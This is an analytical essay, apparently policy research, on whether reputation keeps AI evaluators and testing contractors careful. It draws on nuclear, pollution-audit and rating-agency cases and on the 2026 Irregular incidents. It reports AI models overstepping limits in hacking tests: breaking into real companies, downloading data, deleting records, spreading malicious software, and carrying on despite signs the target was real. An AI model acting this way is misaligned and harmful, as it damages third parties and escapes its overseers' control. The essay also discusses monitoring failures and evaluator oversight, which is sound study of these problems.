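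Because there were few utilities, thorough inspections were affordable and all the chief executives could meet in one room. But the small number can't fully explain the difference, because an association with 180 members could still have inspected a dozen of its worst performers. Publicity can't explain it either, since INPO kept its grades secret from the public. Visibility to other members probably mattered more.

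Legal and financial backing seems to be the most important difference between the two industries. Peach Bottom's problems continued despite INPO's warnings until the regulator stepped in, and adding outside certifiers to Responsible Care had no measurable effect. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other, so an industry may need the state to supply them. The utilities also had more to lose from each other's mistakes, because another meltdown might have ended nuclear power in the United States. Ranking legal and financial backing first is a judgement based on only two industries.

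New reactor companies are now testing how much INPO depends on a small, settled membership. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the regulator would oversee small reactors. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Many of the newcomers have only designs on paper, so they may join when they need a licence and insurance.

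### Where AI developers and contractors fit

| Group | Rough number | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading developers | 9 to 16 | The company's name, but little of its testing |
| Specialist testing firms | A handful | Sometimes not even the name |
| Data and staffing contractors | Unknown, but probably many | Almost nothing |

The range for the number of developers comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and the 2025 scorecard by Wang and colleagues. Five investigations a year would reach 31% of developers even in the larger group, which is enough for deterrence in the example above. But if investigators recognised only one shortcut in five, the chance of detection would fall to 6% in the larger group, or 11% with nine developers. Access to the developers' test records would help more than additional investigators.

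Developers also share a reputation to some extent. When several of them disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026, a customer could reasonably have concluded that AI agents in general were risky. The leading developers are few enough to copy INPO's private meeting, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an organisation that could host it. But they have no common insurer or licensing authority to back up an embarrassing grade. Without that backing, the forum might become more like Responsible Care, with membership serving mainly as a badge.

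The number of specialist testers is harder to determine. OpenAI chose four evaluators to work inside its labs in November 2026, and Irregular had four developers as clients. A testing firm's reputation therefore depends on what a few developers notice and tell each other.

Data and staffing contractors recruit people to write, label and grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. Developers rarely name these contractors, and the work can pass through several subcontractors, so any count of them would be a guess. Outside investigators could check only a tiny share. A developer can check far more, because it receives all the work and can sample each contractor's. But if it mixes the work of ten contractors without recording who did what, it can't tell which of them did poor work. Labelling each batch with its supplier would take little effort and would restore each contractor's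 incentive to take care.

### When there is nobody else to hire

When there are few firms, each one is easier to watch but harder to replace. A testing firm has little to fear from being caught taking shortcuts if it expects its client to keep it on rather than delay a launch.

To include this problem in the earlier example, suppose that when a client wants to leave a contractor, each rival has a 10% chance of having staff free, and that the client stays if it can't find a replacement. There are still five investigations a year.

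| Contractors | Chance of detection | Chance that a rival is free | Expected loss | Does the shortcut pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | $48,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 34% | $165,000 | No |
| 10 | 50% | 61% | $147,000 | No |
| 50 | 10% | 99% | $48,000 | Yes |

Contractors in this example have reason to be careful only if there are between four and 21 of them, because clients can't switch to another contractor if there are fewer and investigators can't keep up if there are more. The number of specialist AI testing firms is probably near the lower limit, and the number of data contractors well above the upper one. Bringing in more competitors would therefore help with testing firms but make data contractors even harder to watch.

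Developers could also pay testing firms to keep some staff in reserve. If each rival's chance of being available rose from 10% to 30% as a result, even two firms would be enough to deter shortcuts in the example.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant suggests another way to punish a supplier that nobody can replace. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so closing it for good would have been costly for everyone who relied on its electricity. The plant was not permanently closed, but the executives responsible for it lost their jobs. Similarly, a developer's contract with a testing firm could give the developer the right to have a manager who skipped a safety check taken off its work while the firm's engineers carry on. The penalty would then fall on the person who chose the shortcut, and the developer would not have to find another testing firm before its next launch.

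## Whether auditors and evaluators protect their own good name

Most customers can't inspect a factory or a test network, so they rely on an auditor who can. The usual reason for trusting the auditor is that its business depends on its good name, since nobody would want a certificate from a firm known for false ones. But an auditor also has a reputation among the firms that hire it, and some of them want an auditor who finds nothing. The auditor hired by the factory that burned in Karachi missed the locked exits.

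### Polluting plants that hired their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, picked at random, moved to a new system:

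- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings earned more.

The engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, whereas honest mistakes would have produced readings both too high and too low. Many auditors had therefore probably written down whatever figure would pass.

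The auditors had a good commercial reason to underreport violations. If six plants in ten exceed the limit, an auditor who reports every violation displeases about six in ten of its clients, and each can hire someone else next year. The regulator might value an honest auditor, but it didn't choose the auditors.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. This matters for the argument about reputation because each firm had the same public name under both systems. The systems differed in who chose the firm, who paid it and whether anyone checked its figures.

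Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile for pollution. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. So honest auditing reduced pollution here partly because the state could punish the violations auditors found.

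The plants received all four changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. Chimneys are also easier to check than AI models. A second engineer can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive them.

### What factory auditors write down

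Short and colleagues looked for similar influences in nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers around the world. Besides the effect of who paid, they found that auditors recorded fewer violations if:

- the team had been to that supplier before
- its members had less experience or less training
- all of them were men.

At least part of the difference in recorded violations probably comes from what auditors notice or choose to write down, since an auditor's training doesn't affect whether a fire exit is locked. But fewer recorded violations could also mean a safer factory. A supplier may have fixed its problems by the second visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't.

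Auditors' poor training and their familiarity with factory managers require different remedies. A poorly trained auditor may care a great deal about its good name, but fear of losing it won't teach the auditor which hazards to look for. An auditor who has become friendly with the managers may see a hazard and not report it. A buyer can address this by sending a new team each time, but in AI testing each new team would have to spend weeks learning how the developer's systems work.

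### When other income keeps a rating agency honest

Rating agencies grade bonds and other investments by how likely they are to be repaid, and the seller of the investment usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high grades to many complicated bundles of mortgages that then collapsed in value. They told their critics that they would never have been lax on purpose, because their reputation was at stake.

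Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, used a mathematical model to examine the defence that concern for reputation keeps rating agencies honest. Investors in the model can't tell whether an agency is committed to honesty or is honest only when honesty is profitable. Concern for reputation restrains a profit-driven agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of its income, the agency sometimes inflates their ratings, and it always does so when its reputation is good enough.

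A hypothetical example shows why the share matters. A rating agency earns $10 million a year from complex products if it rates them honestly and $20 million if it approves them all. Each year that it is lax, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing all its business for good. At a discount rate of 10%, that business is worth ten times what the agency would earn in a year by rating honestly.

| Yearly income from other ratings | Gain from one lax year | Expected loss | Is laxity profitable? |
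| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $5 million | $10 million | $7.5 million | Yes |

Other income deters the agency from approving everything only if a scandal would destroy that income too. If buyers of ordinary ratings kept buying after a scandal, the expected loss would be $5 million in every row, and the agency would always be better off approving everything.

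Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which a central body collects the fee and picks the agency. This model resembles the first two changes in Gujarat.

An agency can also protect its name in a way that makes its ratings worse. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings, even without a conflict of interest. An agency's ratings draw on both public information and its own analysts' findings. Suppose everyone thinks an AI model is safe and one evaluator sees weak signs that it isn't. The evaluator would look more foolish raising a false alarm alone than missing a danger that everyone else missed too. An evaluator that mainly wants to look competent may therefore keep its most useful findings to itself.

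### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

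Under the rating-agency model, a large consultancy has more reason to protect its reputation than a small testing firm, because most of its income comes from other work. But some of Accenture's other income comes from helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Some of those clients might leave if it approved a dangerous model, yet it may also want good relations with the companies that make the models.

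METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. It does accept free use of the developers' models, both for the evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

METR probably cares less about free models than about being able to look inside the companies at all. An evaluator whose findings depend on unpublished data can suddenly lose the material it studies if a developer stops inviting it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

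METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, have described this pressure themselves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they sent three researchers to OpenAI. The company first offered two days but eventually allowed six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually had, and said that apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important. But they also said they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry had influenced how they wrote and edited theirs.

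That concern isn't selfish, because the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting evaluators. But it pushes the evaluator in the same direction as a client's threat to hire someone else.

Six days was also too short for people to read everything. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An honest evaluator can still miss a shortcut if it has too little time.

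Some critics think METR is too close to the companies for its good name to mean much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Short and colleagues' finding about familiar audit teams gives some support to the objection that METR is too close to the companies.

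### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to turn their broad promises about outside evaluators into contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

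Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave), and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them).

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
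| People and time | Six METR staff, with offices and company computers | Six people for four months from Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Material | About what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Selected models, data and records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | The internal messaging system, among other things |
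| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | For Apollo, a list of approved staff |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Varies; Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, subject to redactions |

The details about Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On paper, METR can do much more at Anthropic than any of the four evaluators can do at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety promises, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of one type of training and can set its own priorities within it, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed.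 Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

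But METR's position at Anthropic is exceptional. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish anything. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, so SecureBio has a weaker right to publish than Apollo has at OpenAI. Independent reporting would help most in weapons testing, where market pressure is weakest.

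Both developers still choose their evaluators, rather than having them assigned at random as in Gujarat. METR's funding deals with the conflict of interest over payment, but neither set of terms provides for a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's work.

### The case for keeping things back

Developers have real reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. A full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Details of computing power and training methods are very valuable to competitors, and evaluators may work for several developers in the same year. Anthropic withholds its models' design from METR for that reason, although it says it will generally try to share it, with internal approval, when a question really requires it. The METR team also must not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic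 on other projects.

According to Reuters' sources, the developers also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone who works inside one developer from working inside another at the same time. Watching evaluators would discourage employees from speaking freely, and the ban would shrink an already small supply of qualified people.

Anthropic also argues that a new evaluator needs time to learn how its models operate, so it wants to comment on and approve the evaluator's first reports. This is partly reasonable, since a mistaken accusation could drive customers away from a careful developer. The approval requirement would be easier to accept if it covered only factual errors.

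No rule can fully separate trade secrets from evidence of risk, because some information is both. How quickly a developer's models are improving is commercially sensitive, but the public would need to know it to judge whether the safety work is keeping up. METR's compromise may be the best available. The developer can remove confidential facts, but METR can tell readers that facts were removed and whether the conclusions depended on them. Heavy redaction then makes readers trust the developer somewhat less.

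### What METR found in unpublished evidence

Three METR reviews from 2026 show how an evaluator behaves under different terms. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and published both its original review and an updated one.

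In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developer's wishes and cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

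A customer who had read everything Anthropic published would therefore have overestimated its monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold each example, but readers got the same impression as if it had selected the flattering ones. Only someone with inside access could have corrected that impression.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review, which predates METR's new terms. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. But one published review can't show that a veto is harmless, because a blocked review would never appear. METR also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so it could catch differences between the private and public versions but not something missing from both.

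The November review used much more evidence, including staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted parts of the review. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that the cuts included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR on part of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

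These reviews are evidence against the view that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. All three contained something Anthropic would have preferred not to read, and the company gave METR wider access five months after the first. A developer may gain trust by inviting criticism, especially just before selling shares to the public. None of these reviews tested whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that required it to delay an important model.

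Anthropic's August report also completely redacted one incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude objected to the redaction when Anthropic had it review the report. Claude considered the incident one of the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

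### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which tests the company dropped and which warnings it ignored. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told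 that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't judge whether the three shared more than the work required or whether OpenAI enforced its rules more strictly because the information was embarrassing.

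Other employees have to decide what to tell evaluators without knowing which account is right. Fewer will speak honestly with evaluators if they think they could lose their jobs for it, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. The terms announced in November won't reassure a nervous employee, because someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list can't discuss a rushed test with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing.

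In the week Balesni left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Balesni asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary and says nobody had a good answer. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter in September asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

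### Rewarding auditors for the right thing

If a government paid evaluators for each shortcut they caught, it could end up rewarding the careless ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows how such bounties can backfire, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which private auditors decide how much effort to make and AI companies learn to adapt to them. The companies cut corners only when their auditor is careless. A careful auditor therefore finds nothing and earns no bounty, while a careless one occasionally catches an offence by chance and gets paid.

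Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors every time, except when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. With some invented figures, suppose that thorough work costs an auditor $20,000, that a careless auditor spends nothing and catches one shortcut in five, and that the payment is $50,000 under either scheme. If the government discovers every miss, the auditors earn on average:

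| | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty for each shortcut caught | −$20,000 | $10,000 |
| Fee unless the auditor missed a shortcut | $30,000 | $10,000 |

Under the bounty, careful auditors lose money and either leave the market or become careless, so companies no longer have auditors to fear. The second scheme reverses this, but with these figures it works only if the government finds more than half of the shortcuts that careless auditors miss. It therefore needs a check like Gujarat's, where engineers went back and measured again.

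A government institute such as CAISI could check AI evaluators' work by repeating a random sample of each evaluator's tests. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would be harder, because only a few organisations have the skills and some of them have conflicts of interest with particular developers. A central fund could still pay the evaluators, and a body other than the developer could choose among those that qualify.

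Readers of an audit also need to know how much it could have uncovered, which the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to show. The lowest level is a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, which gives auditors deeper access to internal information and staff.

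METR's work inside Anthropic probably comes close to the second level. OpenAI's four assessments are harder to place, because each covers a single topic and the access varies. A label would let a bank or a ministry see that difference without comparing contracts. It would also protect honest evaluators, since one that had six days and a list of approved interviewees could use the label to show how little it had been able to rule out.

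## An AI testing contractor that failed: Irregular in 2026

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack before their developers release them. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe, a Romanian business site relaying a CNBC report. In 2026, models from four of its clients, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, broke into real organisations during its tests. In theory, such a firm should be easy to deter from carelessness, because its few clients are experts who see its work up close and it has a lot to lose.

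### Break-ins that nobody noticed

In these tests, a model has to find information hidden on a made-up company's network. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines they used were online. OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off some of their usual safeguards.

The earliest known break-in, in January, involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. More followed in the spring. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the made-up target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, and then got into a security company's database. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

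Neither Irregular nor its clients noticed the break-ins at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how they were discovered. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a separate OpenAI test. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. It identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

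Irregular then told its other clients:

| Developer | How it learned | When it learned | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its own search | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular | Late July | First week of August |
| Google | From Irregular | Late July | 18 September |

### Why Google was last

Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Auch Google-KI Gemini ist aus Testsystemen ausgebrochen*, a German public radio report, gives the same order of events. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, but said it hadn't informed the public because the break-ins had done no damage. It had apparently considered going public and decided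 against it.

Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look, and none of these three companies had invited Gemini.

Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale criticised Google for disclosing the incidents too late, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. But Google might well have succeeded in keeping them secret. Its silence lasted about seven weeks and ended because of a newspaper rather than a customer, a victim or a regulator.

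### Rare break-ins and an open connection

Irregular has given reasons why the break-ins were hard to spot. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help because it flags hacking, which is what these tests consist of.

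Anthropic's three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen runs would have had a 0.4% chance of seeing one of the six.

The open connection should have been much easier to find. An engineer could have tried to reach an outside website from a test machine before the test began, without reading any records. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Each affected run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left time to intervene.

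Anthropic had used AI agents to search the records quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs, including the January break-in, in August while collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

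So detection depended on an accident at a competitor. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders in July, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to search, and Irregular might have kept running tests with the connection open.

Contracts could make the next discovery less dependent on luck. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, points out that most incident clauses cover only the client's own project, so a tester doesn't have to tell one client about a fault it discovers during another's tests, even if both used the same equipment. The commentary recommends requiring testers to disclose such faults and to keep a dated record of the network settings for every run, so that they can work out later who was affected. Irregular did pass on the news quickly, telling OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

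### One fault in four announcements

Contractors often escape blame because nobody outside knows that they were involved. Irregular did not, since Anthropic named it in the first announcement. The public still took seven weeks to learn how far the problem extended. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the delay changed how people understood the events. Four developers losing control of four models looks like a story about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. (Constantin also reports that Irregular told all four developers about the breaches, but by Anthropic's dates it was Anthropic that told Irregular.)

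Irregular now says that the disclosures all concern the same issue. In August it traced that issue to a single test scenario, the one whose company shared its name with a real one. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. The shared name explains why models attacked one particular company, but not why a model in another scenario scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated business.

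Irregular's description also implies that models from several clients targeted the company with the shared name. There may therefore be fewer victims than break-ins, but outsiders can't count the victims because the developers haven't named them.

The August post was misleading about how many clients were involved. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although further down it referred to "some of the relevant parties". Google had not yet commented publicly, and Irregular has since said that it told every affected developer in late July. A reader in August would reasonably have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved. A confidentiality agreement may have prevented Irregular from naming Google, but it could have left Google unnamed without saying that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment.

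It also became less clear over time how much of the fault was Irregular's. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to bad behaviour by Claude, which had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew part of that defence in September, after its researchers replayed sections of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the models' behaviour as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards continuing.

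This affects who loses business, because customers have more reason to leave over a reckless model than over how a contractor set up a test. Until September, customers had an explanation that made the model look better. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it and for publishing the run that made its model look worst.

The clients may share responsibility for the connection. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for these tests, so each side had its own idea of how they would run. An audience trying to punish the right firm would have to divide the blame among a contractor that left a connection open, developers that didn't check it, and models that should have stopped.

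### The clients stayed

In its announcement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would continue to work closely with Irregular and take part in the firm's planned paper on safer testing. StartupCafe reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they were continuing the relationship. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said in September that her team had worked with its "training partner" on changes to the tests, which suggests that Google didn't plan to end the relationship either.

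These statements date from the first two months, and a developer can keep a contractor while giving it less work. Developers don't normally publish what they spend on each tester, so an outsider would struggle to notice a reduction.

Anthropic changed its terms, so outside firms must now meet set requirements before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. The US government agencies that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied responded similarly to allegations of fraud, by keeping the supplier but tightening the contract.

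Irregular's clients probably stayed mainly because few other firms do this work. They also had less reason to be angry than customers who had been cheated. As far as anyone has reported, Irregular hadn't deceived them about a result, and Anthropic admitted to some of the same omissions. Switching testers would also have meant leaving a firm that had just found and closed a dangerous gap for one that might not have looked for gaps of its own.

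### A quick repair and a slow explanation

Irregular's first public response was a post calling for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Within about a week, the firm had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and didn't plan to restore it without a new way of containing them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

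Testing a model without internet access may underestimate it, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular also promised to have people read more of the records, set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and check before each run that no real company now uses the name of a fictional one.

Irregular was much less willing to say what had happened. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that a company spokesperson had declined to say whether any other clients were affected, citing the ongoing investigation. At least one other client was affected, and Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

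The post later that month gave no total either, only words like "handful" and "vast majority". The critics interviewed for The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* were scathing. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found nothing in the post that an outsider could check. He also noticed that Irregular had offered three explanations for the shared company name: someone overlooked it, the real website was too obscure to find, or such websites can appear after a test has been written. Each explanation calls for a different fix. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought a testing firm should have solved its monitoring problems before selling tests.

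After Google disclosed its incidents, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that human error and time pressures had caused them, Bloomberg reports. He said staff had not set up the isolation as intended, and that the repair was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day.

Irregular made the urgent repair at once, but it explained the cause piecemeal and gave no total number of incidents. Concern for its reputation could explain both the quick repair and the incomplete disclosure. A firm that wants to keep its clients has to show them that it has fixed the problem, while a full public count of the break-ins would mostly have informed people who aren't its clients. Fear of lawsuits could explain the incomplete disclosure equally well, since models on Irregular's network had broken into other people's computers.

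### A mistake, a shortcut or both

A safety shortcut, unlike a mistake, is meant to save time or money. Irregular clearly delivered less than it promised, because its clients expected an isolated network, but it is harder to establish whether it did so to save time or money.

Several facts point to a mistake. Irregular gained nothing from the open connection. It says it normally checks that made-up company names don't belong to anyone, but missed this one. The New York Times found a message at OpenAI in which someone raised a problem and a manager decided to carry on, but no report has produced a similar message in Irregular's case. The confusion between Irregular and its clients over procedures also suggests that each may have thought the other had taken care of the isolation.

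But Lahav mentioned time pressures, and Irregular's August post says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. That isn't long to run thousands of simulations and also confirm that the network is sealed. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping the models offline was a matter of "basic control measures". The fault persisted, or kept coming back, from January until at least May. One hurried evening could explain a wrong setting, but it wouldn't explain why nobody found the fault during several months of tests.

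Most likely, someone made an honest mistake and hurried working methods then kept it hidden. If those methods were a shortcut, the developers probably share responsibility for it, because they wanted results within days and could have checked the connection themselves.

The missing check is more surprising given how much Irregular had to lose. Suppose that testing the isolation properly before every round would have cost $500,000 a year. For a business worth $450 million, that spending would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of losing the business by just over 0.1 percentage points. Much of the firm's value also depended on its clients' trust. Sequoia, an investor in Irregular, had praised the firm's "unprecedented access" to the leading developers, according to Bloomberg.

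Perhaps the managers expected clients to stay whatever happened, and so far clients have stayed. More probably, nobody considered how clients would react, because nobody imagined that the network was open. Fear of a damaged reputation can make a firm guard against a danger it has thought of, but it does much less about a danger the firm wrongly believes it has dealt with, unless the fear is general enough to make people check things they are sure of.

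### How a public institute handled a similar failure

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar failure the same summer. On 25 July it began a routine hacking test and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed which networks the models could attack, but not what they could do on the internet.

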